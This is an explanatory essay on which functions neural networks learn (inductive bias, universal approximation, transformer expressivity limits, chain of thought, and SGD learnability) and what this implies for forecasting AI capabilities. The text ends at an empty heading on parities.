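# Which functions neural networks learn, and what that tells a forecaster of AI capabilities

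## What a network learns, and what a forecaster needs to know about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or some text, and computes an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Changing the weights changes the function, and training searches for weights that make the outputs match a set of examples. Many functions match any given set of examples equally well. The one the network learns determines how it behaves on inputs outside that set, and so what it can do.

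Forecasts of AI capabilities usually rest on a view, stated or not, of what neural networks learn. A forecaster might assume that networks only memorize, that they find general rules once they are large enough, or that their errors will keep falling along a smooth curve. Several partial theories bear on these views, but they answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

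### One weight and two examples

The smallest neural network has a single weight w that multiplies the input: f(x) = w·x. Suppose it has to learn a courier's fees from two past deliveries, one of 1 kilometre that cost 3 euros and one of 2 kilometres that cost 6. If w starts at 1, the outputs are 1 and 2, which are too low by 2 and 4. Training lowers a number called the loss, here the average squared error, which starts at (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The slope of the loss is −10, so increasing w would lower it. Gradient descent changes the weight by a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 2 and the loss drops to 2.5. The next step brings the weight to 2.5 and the loss to 0.625, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large model follows the same procedure but adjusts billions of weights at once. Each step usually uses a random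 sample of the data, in which case the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

The target function is the rule the courier actually uses to set fees. The trained network outputs 15 euros for a 5-kilometre delivery, which is correct if the courier charges 3 euros a kilometre at every distance. If the courier also adds a 4-euro surcharge on trips beyond 3 kilometres, the true fee is 19 euros and the network's output is 4 euros too low, even though training was identical in both cases and ended with a perfect fit. Test error is the error on examples not used in training, and a network generalizes to the extent that its test error is low too.

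A language model fits the same description. Its input is the text so far, and its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and 1/2 gives 1 bit. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The loss above that minimum is called the excess loss.

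*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reduces a deep learning system to four components: the architecture, the data, the objective, and the learning rule together with the random starting weights. Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight at every step. According to the paper, the outcome is still hard to predict because the components interact in complex ways.

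### Why the data do not settle the function

The surcharge was a small case of a general problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version in which we can count the possibilities. The inputs and outputs of a function are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Someone observes that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and wants to predict where it maps 0.

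Such a function is a list of 19 entries, each with 19 possible values. The observations fix three entries and leave 16 free, so 19^16 (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the data. For each of the 19 possible values, exactly 19^15 of these functions send 0 to that value, so the data don't favor any output for 0.

Most people would still guess f(x) = x. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), where one divides by 19 and keeps the remainder, fits just as well, because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. This function sends 0 to 9. Restricting a learner to a small family of candidates, such as the 361 straight lines, protects against overfitting, which is doing much worse on new data than on the training data. But neither the data nor the size of a family shows which small family contains the target. The second function also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Whichever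 of these two families contains the target does well, and the other does badly. A preference for low-degree polynomials does not solve this problem in general either, because it does very badly on the easily described rule "round down to the nearest ten".

This is a No Free Lunch result. The computer scientist David Wolpert made such results well known in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner performs at chance on inputs it has not seen, so a learner that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others.

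Holding back some data as a check does not solve this problem. If a learner draws fitting functions at random until one also passes on three held-back points, that function is right on six inputs, but its values on the other 13 are as random as before. Relying on a kind of guess that worked on past problems does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when whole problems take the place of single inputs. In their evolutionary illustration, creatures each have one of the possible functions built in, in equal numbers, and survive a day only if their function gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, every survivor is correct on 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, with a new input, one in 19 survives, which is the same rate as for creatures that had never faced selection.

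A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some functions that fit the data to others, and learning is impossible without one. Networks evidently have a bias that suits many real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this bias matches the structure of real data. The theorem counts all targets equally, and nearly all of those are patternless tables that no program could compress, whereas real datasets compress well and networks lean towards compressible functions. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they ask in which description language the functions should be short, and point out that appealing to past success is the argument from experience again. The objection matters more to a philosopher of induction than to a forecaster, who can take it as given that the world has regularities. But the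 forecaster still needs a premise about the bias to infer anything about new inputs from a model's fit to its training data.

### Five questions that forecasts run together

- Can the architecture compute the target function for some setting of its weights? This is expressivity. The one-weight network has no setting that yields the courier's surcharge, and no amount of data would change that. A yes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Theorems say that networks can approximate practically any function, but as Ebtekar and colleagues note, the same is true of histograms.
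- Will training find such a setting with a feasible amount of data and compute? This is learnability. Good weights can exist without gradient descent ever reaching them.
- Among the functions that fit the training data, which one does the network settle on? Here the inductive bias decides, and theorists disagree about whether it amounts to a preference for simple functions.
- How fast does the error fall as models grow? The usual description is a power law, c·x^(−a), where x is the number of weights, the amount of data or the compute, a is the exponent and c the coefficient. Small differences in the exponent have large consequences. With a = 0.1, halving the excess loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand times, the compute. With a = 0.05 it takes 2^20, about a million times.
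- When does a given ability appear? Loss is an average over all text, and it can fall smoothly while success on one task jumps from almost nothing to almost always, a pattern known as emergence.

A forecast can be right on four of these and wrong on the fifth. A forecaster who argues that transformers can represent any algorithm, so a larger one will learn this algorithm, has considered expressivity but not learnability or bias. One who argues that loss will fall by a tenth, so the model will be able to do a week's work alone, has not explained how a drop in average loss leads to that particular ability.

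### Extending a trend or reasoning from a mechanism

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes two broad ways to forecast capabilities. The first is to measure past progress and extend the line. The second is to start from what drives progress, such as computing power, the supply of training data and the effort needed to check answers, and work out how hard a task should be.

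The best-known trend line comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the leading horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it was roughly five hours, so the trend implied about 5 × 2^(12/7), or 16 hours, by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some recent acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end estimate to more than 100 hours.

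Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability, fitting each curve to early data and scoring it on later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no change in slope, but it also had the least early data.

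Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the opposite mistake in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. The next model released departed from the plateau they had projected, as the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. The forecaster is in the same position here as the learner that has observed three of 19 values. An exponential and an S-curve can both fit the points so far, so the forecaster has to choose between them using something other than those points.

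Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can help a forecaster predict what the early data can't show. The essay's example is an epidemic. In standard epidemiology, if each case infects three others while everyone is still susceptible, current infections peak when two thirds of the population have caught the disease, because each case then infects only one more. That is 20,000 cases in a town of 30,000 and 2 million in a city of 3 million. The counts from the first weeks look alike in both places, so no curve fitted to them could locate the peak, but someone who knows the mechanism needs only the population size to calculate it.

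For a forecaster who can't explain what drives a trend, the essay recommends assuming that the trend will, on average, last about as long again as it has so far. If the present era of scaling began seven years ago, this rule of thumb gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within the next two years. The rule is a sensible default, but it doesn't indicate what would end the trend or which tasks would stall first.

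Understanding mechanisms also helps with tasks where every model scores zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do that omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. Erdil concludes that extrapolation predicts the pace of progress better on tasks that models already do passably, and that reasoning from first principles works better on the rest. The first claim is well supported. The evidence for the second is mostly failed extrapolations, many of which were based on the kind of AI that existed at the time and not on a measured trend. The main example of a first-principles forecast is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, based on the brain's estimated computing power and the growth of computer speed, and it cannot be checked yet.

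A theory of what networks learn also leaves out some causes of a bend in the capability trend, such as changes in the research process. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI doing AI research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI).

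A forecaster also needs to know what the trend line measures. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks where a program can check the answer, but that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long.

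### How far the theory has got

Simon and colleagues offer the most useful survey, partly because they are optimists. They argue that a "learning mechanics", a physics of the training process, is emerging, and they point to five lines of work.

In one line of research, theorists solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. In a second, they let the width of a network go to infinity, which simplifies the equations and reveals two regimes. Training only reweights fixed internal features in the kernel regime, but changes the features themselves in the feature-learning regime. A third line collects simple empirical laws, such as the power laws for loss. A fourth concerns the settings of training, and engineers can already use its results to tune the step size on a small model and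 carry it over to a large one. A fifth documents regularities across systems. For example, two image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when given the same random noise.

Scaling-law exponents are close to what a forecaster most wants to know, but Simon and colleagues write that no framework can robustly predict them in advance from the dataset and architecture across realistic settings. They treat this as the decisive test for any theory of scaling. Which factors affect the exponents is also unsettled. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that an exponent can change with how engineers preprocess the data, while *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that such details change only the coefficient. Forecasters therefore measure the exponent on smaller models and extend the line, so even a loss forecast presented as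 following from theory is, for now, an extrapolation of a trend.

Simon and colleagues say that researchers have precisely characterized neural networks' supposed inductive bias toward simple functions only in highly specific settings. They also place a model's capabilities at the level of its "psychology", which is farthest from the mechanics they have in mind. That mechanics describes coarse averages such as the loss, so even if it succeeded on their own terms, it would not settle when a model will be able to do a particular job. They expect their open problems to be solved within the next decade, but many capability forecasts come due sooner.

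## Checking whether the architecture can compute the task

The one-weight network cannot compute the courier's surcharge. A forecaster can likewise check whether a large model's architecture can compute a harder task. The best-known theorem on the subject rules out almost nothing. Newer results on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, identify tasks that a model cannot do, but only under stated conditions, and a forecast based on these results must include the same conditions.

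### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, which is a row of units between the input and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cᵣσ(wᵣ·x + bᵣ)

Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* gives a strong form of the theorem. For a continuous σ, networks of this kind with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes on any bounded region if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

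A common activation function is ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three ReLU units are enough for the courier, whose fee is 3 euros a kilometre plus 4 euros on trips beyond 3 kilometres:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 400·ReLU(x − 3) − 400·ReLU(x − 3.01)

At 2 kilometres the output is 6. At 5 kilometres it is 15 + 800 − 796 = 19, which is the true fee. The network is wrong only in the ten metres after the 3-kilometre mark, where its fee climbs steeply instead of jumping. Larger weights would shorten that stretch.

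The theorem leaves out most of what a forecaster needs. It doesn't give the number of units required, which can be enormous, or establish whether training would find the weights. It also covers only a bounded region of inputs. Beyond 3.01 kilometres, the courier network adds 3 euros for every further kilometre. If the courier charges a flat 60 euros for trips over 20 kilometres, the network can match the price perfectly up to 10 kilometres and still get those longer trips wrong.

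Fitting a finite dataset well takes an even smaller network. According to a formula in Hutter's tutorial, 360 hidden units are enough to classify all 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The formula holds for any labels, so 360 units could also fit randomly assigned ones.

Like networks and histograms, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* adds lookup tables to the list. An argument about AI timelines that rests on universal approximation would apply equally to polynomials, which nobody expects to automate a job.

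### Why depth helps

The number of parameters a network needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a function has n inputs and smoothness s (roughly, how many times it can be differentiated). For a typical such function, the number of parameters needed to reduce the error to ε grows as ε^(−n/s). *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) works out a case with 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, which requires about 10^1000 parameters. The number is so large because dividing each of 1,000 axes into ten intervals creates a grid of 10^1000 cells, and a typical function can behave differently in each.

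Functions that people care about usually have more structure. For example, you can add a thousand numbers by repeatedly adding two. Poggio calls a function compositionally sparse if it is built from parts that each take at most k inputs, where k stays small even when the whole function has many inputs. A deep network that matches this structure needs a number of parameters proportional to ε^(−k/s) for each part. With k = 2, an error of ε = 0.1 and s = 1, that is about 100 parameters per part. A tree that combines 1,000 inputs in pairs has 999 parts, so it needs around 100,000 parameters, ignoring constants and the build-up of error from level to level.

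Depth matters because each layer can reuse what the layer before it computed. For example, the "tent" function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units compute it as 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). Feeding the output back into the same function doubles the number of straight segments each time, so ten layers with 20 units in total produce a zigzag of 2^10 = 1,024 segments. A network with one hidden layer gets at most one bend from each unit, so it needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same zigzag. It would need more than a million to match twenty layers with 40 units in total.

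Such zigzags are an extreme case. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out that deep networks can express some of these fractal-like functions far more efficiently than shallow ones but still fail to learn them in practice.

Poggio goes further, arguing that every function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time is compositionally sparse, because any computation is a series of small operations. This helps explain why deep networks of a feasible size can represent so much. But it does little to distinguish one task from another, since nearly every task anyone would want to forecast is in this class. The argument also allows the network's depth to grow with the length of the input, whereas a real transformer has the same number of layers however long the prompt is.

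### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and updates all the lists together, layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each list using weighted averages of information from other lists, and then a small network processes each list separately. One pass through the layers produces one output token.

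Theorists describe the power of such a pass by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. Depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output, and it must stay the same however long the input is. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. Gates may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³. Theorists usually also require that a single simple procedure generate the circuits for all lengths, so that nobody can build the answers into the circuit for each length. TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but its circuits can't carry out a chain of dependent steps that lengthens with the input.

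Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if its internal numbers have on the order of log n bits. Such proofs essentially replace each part of the transformer with a circuit. A shallow circuit with MAJORITY gates can compute a weighted average of n short numbers, so a fixed number of layers becomes a fixed number of shallow circuits stacked on top of one another.

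The assumption about precision is reasonable, and a forecaster need not worry much about the exact number format. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 bits, just enough to give each position its own number, and real models compute with a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer assumed infinite precision. If the number of bits does not grow at all, the bound tightens to AC⁰, the same class without MAJORITY gates, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the TC⁰ bound still holds at precisions far beyond anything practical.

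Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that a single pass cannot solve exactly for all sufficiently long inputs, including solving systems of linear equations, planning, and deciding whether a logical formula has any satisfying assignment (the satisfiability problem, or SAT). They suggest that the cause is parallelism. Transformers are practical to train at scale because they process all positions at once, and any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits. They call this idea speculative, but if it is right, a new architecture could avoid these limits only by being slower to train.

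### Five cups and a list of shuffles

Nearly all these limits depend on unproved assumptions, and a simple task shows how. Given five cups in a row and a list of n shuffles, the task is to output the cups' final order.

The order of the shuffles matters. Suppose one shuffle swaps the first two cups and another swaps the second and third. A ball that starts under the first cup ends up in third place if the shuffles happen in that order, and in second place if they're reversed. Order doesn't matter for a coin that someone turns over at some steps and leaves alone at others. Counting the turns and checking whether the total is odd is enough to tell which side ends up on top, and a TC⁰ circuit can do this. Shuffles of up to four cups break down into a fixed number of counting problems like this one, but shuffles of five cups don't.

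David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth that grows as log n. If a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists think the two classes differ, but this was unproved in August 2026. That month, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even a weaker statement as open, namely that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

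A network can overcome this obstacle if its depth grows slowly with the input. Two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle, so the network can merge the list in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten rounds, and a list of about a million takes twenty. One way to get the extra depth is to use a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a logarithmic number of loops gives strictly more computational power than the same number of written steps.

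### What written steps add

Most language models now get their extra steps by writing out a chain of thought. The model generates intermediate text and reads it back before it answers, so each new token comes from another full pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their 2022 theorem does not cover this case. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that written steps let transformers solve some problems that would otherwise be intractable at a fixed depth.

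For the cups, the model can write down the order after each shuffle, using the previous order and the current shuffle. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible shuffles, so each step is equivalent to looking up one entry in a table of 14,400. A list of n shuffles takes n steps. If the model can already combine 20 shuffles reliably in one pass, it can write down the order after every twentieth shuffle instead, and 1,000 shuffles then take 50 steps.

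*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training transformers to combine permutations of five objects, with and without the partial results as a chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. The paper also proves that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, where T is a polynomial in the input length. Each written token can record the output of one gate, and later passes look up the outputs they need.

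The number of steps determines how much the transformer gains:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem solvable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

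In the first row, the 20 written steps add nothing that a TC⁰ circuit could not already do. Twenty binary digits have only about a million possible values. For an input of a million tokens, the circuit is allowed enough gates to try every one of those scratchpads in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with the model's rules.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the result on P by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, but the text it generates records every move. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

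Several of these proofs use a simplified form of attention, in which each position averages only the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers proved in 2026 that softmax transformers with log n bits of precision can also simulate any Turing machine if they can write an unlimited number of steps. Other recent work has begun to establish the minimum number of written steps for particular problems, which is closer to what a forecaster could use.

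### Using the theorems in a forecast

A forecast that stays within the conditions might read: "If this model has to give the final order of the cups in one pass, without tools, there is a list length beyond which it will make mistakes." The theorems support this forecast, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. They don't give the length, so the forecaster has to measure it by testing the model on longer and longer lists.

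The theorem alone implies little about a finite model. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle. If a shuffle takes five tokens, the window holds about 51,000 shuffles, and merging them in pairs takes 16 rounds. A model that used two layers for each round would need 32 layers, and large models commonly have more. So some setting of the weights could, in principle, do the task in one pass for every list that fits in the window. When a real model fails on a list of 50 shuffles, the more likely explanation is that training did not produce such weights.

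The same arithmetic undercuts a proposal in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper to test conjectures in complexity theory by training transformers. They suggest that if a transformer solved longer instances of a problem perfectly, that would hint that the problem is in TC⁰. But the 32-layer model would pass this test at any length that fits in the window, whether or not the five-cup task is in TC⁰.

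The theorems are also about solving every instance exactly. SAT is very hard in the worst case, yet ordinary software solves many large instances from engineering. A forecaster interested in those instances has to ask how hard the typical one is.

The unproved assumptions deserve less than full confidence after the autumn of 2026. In October, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time to solve SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In response, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his probability that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%. (NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, including SAT.) In November both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his probability to 96%.

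A proof of P ≠ NP would settle only some of the limits on transformers. It would establish that no single pass can solve SAT in general, because TC⁰ lies inside P, but it would leave open whether one pass is enough for linear equations or for the cups. At least one limit needs no unproven assumption. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column of a table, lies outside the strictest version of TC⁰, and Chiang's result places transformers inside that version.

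A failed assumption might also make no practical difference. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new algorithm for SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. If someone proved that TC⁰ equals NC¹, the circuits for the cups might be just as impractical.

Positive results need the same care. The result that a model can solve every problem in P by writing out intermediate steps means only that some setting of the weights would work, and a polynomial number of steps can still be very large. Solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns by the standard method takes about 1000³/3, or 333 million, multiplications. At one token per multiplication, writing them out would take over a thousand times the length of a 256,000-token window.

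A model that can run code can solve the equations much more easily by writing a few lines that call a standard routine. A laptop then finishes the multiplications in well under a second, and the program is the same length for ten equations or 1,000. For the cups, a short loop handles a list of any length. None of the one-pass theorems applies here, because the computation happens outside the network. Many of the models whose abilities people now forecast are agents that can use a computer, so their remaining limits are those of computers in general. If P ≠ NP, for example, neither these agents nor the programmers they might replace can solve every large SAT problem in polynomial time.

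## Estimating whether training will find the function

Even if some setting of a transformer's weights would combine a long list of shuffles in one pass, gradient descent still has to find it. This is easier when getting part of the function right lowers the loss, because training can then build the rest on that part. If only the complete function lowers the loss, training has almost nothing to guide it. For simple targets, theorists have worked out how many examples training needs in each case.

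### Fixed features

The easiest case to analyse is the kernel regime, where training only reweights the features that the random starting weights provide. The target then splits into independent patterns, or modes, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the fixed features express it. Under gradient descent, the error left in a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), so a mode with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to learn. Smooth and low-degree patterns usually have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first, a tendency called spectral bias.

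Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for the eigenvalues. It needs only the form of the kernel (a measure of how similar two inputs look to the fixed features) and the variance of the data in each direction. Take a kernel that weakens by a factor of 10 with each degree, and data with a variance of 1 in a main direction and 0.01 in a faint one:

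- A linear pattern in the main direction has an eigenvalue of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- A quadratic pattern in the main direction has 0.01 × 1² = 0.01.
- A linear pattern in the faint direction has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The network learns the quadratic pattern before the faint linear one, so "low degree first" holds only among directions of similar strength. The formula predicted learning curves well on several large image collections and less well on simpler data such as MNIST and tables. Three-layer networks whose features did change learned the patterns in the same order but with shorter delays. In those networks, a pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue took about ten times as long to learn.

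A learner with fixed features needs many examples when the target depends on combinations of inputs. A set of 100 inputs contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If the inputs are statistically alike, the features weight all triples equally, and the learner has to estimate a coefficient for each triple even if the target uses only one. Learning a polynomial of degree k in d inputs therefore takes on the order of d^k examples. For k = 3 and d = 100, that is a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

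### Finding the relevant inputs one at a time

A network that changes its features can do much better if the target has the right structure. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies targets that depend on a few unknown inputs out of many. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and compare the product x₁x₂x₃ with the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

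In the staircase, x₁ is easy to find because the average of the output times x₁ is 1, whereas for an irrelevant input it is 0. Once the network has a feature for x₁, it can detect that the average of the output times x₁x₂ is also 1, which identifies x₂. It can then find x₃ in the same way. The network can't find the inputs of the bare product one at a time this way, because the output is uncorrelated with every single input and every pair, and correlates only with the product of the right three inputs.

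A network with random starting weights picks up that correlation very faintly. For a product of k out of d inputs, the signal in the gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which is 1/100 for three inputs out of 100. The noise from a single example is about 1, so detecting the signal takes about 100² = 10,000 examples, or about d^(k−1) in general.

The leap extends this count to sums of products. If the products are added one at a time, each introduces some number of new inputs. The leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes the largest as small as possible. For instance, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because the best order is the one written, and its last product introduces four new inputs. A target with leap 1 has the merged-staircase property.

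Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjecture that online SGD, which uses each example once, takes about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps. Each step computes a gradient over d inputs, so the total computation grows as d^max(leap, 2). With 100 inputs, the estimates are:

| Target | Leap | Examples with fixed features | Examples (steps) with online SGD | Operations with online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10⁶ | 10² | 10⁴ |
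| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10¹² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |

Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the product of six inputs makes the formula longer but cuts the cost from ten billion examples to ten thousand.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth, apart from some special choices of coefficients. The paper proves a version for two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs and a class of nested products. The proof applies to a modified SGD that trains the first layer before the second and keeps the weights within bounds. The evidence for unmodified SGD is experimental. In one run, a network of 300 neurons learned a sum of four products that introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The loss fell in separate drops, with long plateaus while the network was finding the next group of inputs, so a flat loss curve does not show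 that training has stopped making progress.

### Gaussian inputs

Later work has found much more efficient methods for Gaussian inputs. In the simplest setting, the output y = g(z) depends on a single weighted sum z of the inputs, and the network has to find the weights. Theorists break g down into Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, whose polynomial correlates with the output.

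If g(z) = z³ − 3z, the information exponent is 3, and online SGD needs about d² examples, where d is the number of inputs, or 10,000 examples for 100 inputs. Plain SGD relies on averages of the output times some function of the inputs. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that these averages contain no signal when that function is a polynomial of degree below the information exponent. Smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed to d^(3/2), or 1,000 for 100 inputs, which matches the known lower bound for methods that use only such averages.

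Transforming the output first gets around this bound. For z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324, so the cube of the output correlates with the hidden sum. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the output can achieve. Here it is 1, so the number of examples needed falls to about d, or 100.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) explains how SGD can make this transformation by itself if it uses each example twice. The first step changes the weights by an amount proportional to y. When the network processes the same example again, its response already depends on y, so the second step contains y², y³ and higher powers. The y³ term has a factor of (ηd)², where η is the size of the first step. This term is comparable to the ordinary one if ηd is 1, but if ηd is 0.01, it is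 about 10,000 times smaller and training is as slow as the information exponent predicts. The paper also gives a method that never reuses an example. It updates the output layer first, with a large step, which introduces y². This is enough to learn z³ − 3z, because y² correlates with z² − 1.

Most of the targets theorists usually study can be learned from relatively few examples in this way. The generative exponent of a polynomial is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extended the idea to targets with several hidden sums. Learning these targets takes about d^max(1, k*/2) examples, where k* is their extended measure. For polynomials and ReLU networks, k* is at most 2, so about d examples are enough.

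Damian, Lee and Bruna used a specialized algorithm. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a two-layer network can also learn such polynomials, with about d examples and d² operations. Its step size must be moderately large, and the first layer has to stop training at the right moment. If it stops too early, noise remains, and if it stops too late, all the neurons line up with the strongest hidden direction and miss the others. The proof excludes targets in which one direction becomes detectable only after the network has found another, so it doesn't cover staircases, where learning in stages matters most.

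SGD is slow without reuse or a similar technique. Earlier lower bounds mostly replaced the noise in SGD with artificial or worst-case noise. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyses the noise that SGD actually produces. It proves that when the signal is weak, the weights move almost like a random walk, so a function with information exponent k requires about d^max(k−1, 1) examples. The result covers two-layer networks and, if the gradients are well behaved, deeper ones.

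They also studied a rapidly oscillating target, the sine of a weighted sum whose weights grow with d. Two-layer networks make almost no progress on it in e^(d^(1/3)) steps, or about 10⁴³ steps for a million inputs. This holds even if every neuron computes a sine, so that a single neuron could match the target exactly.

### Parities

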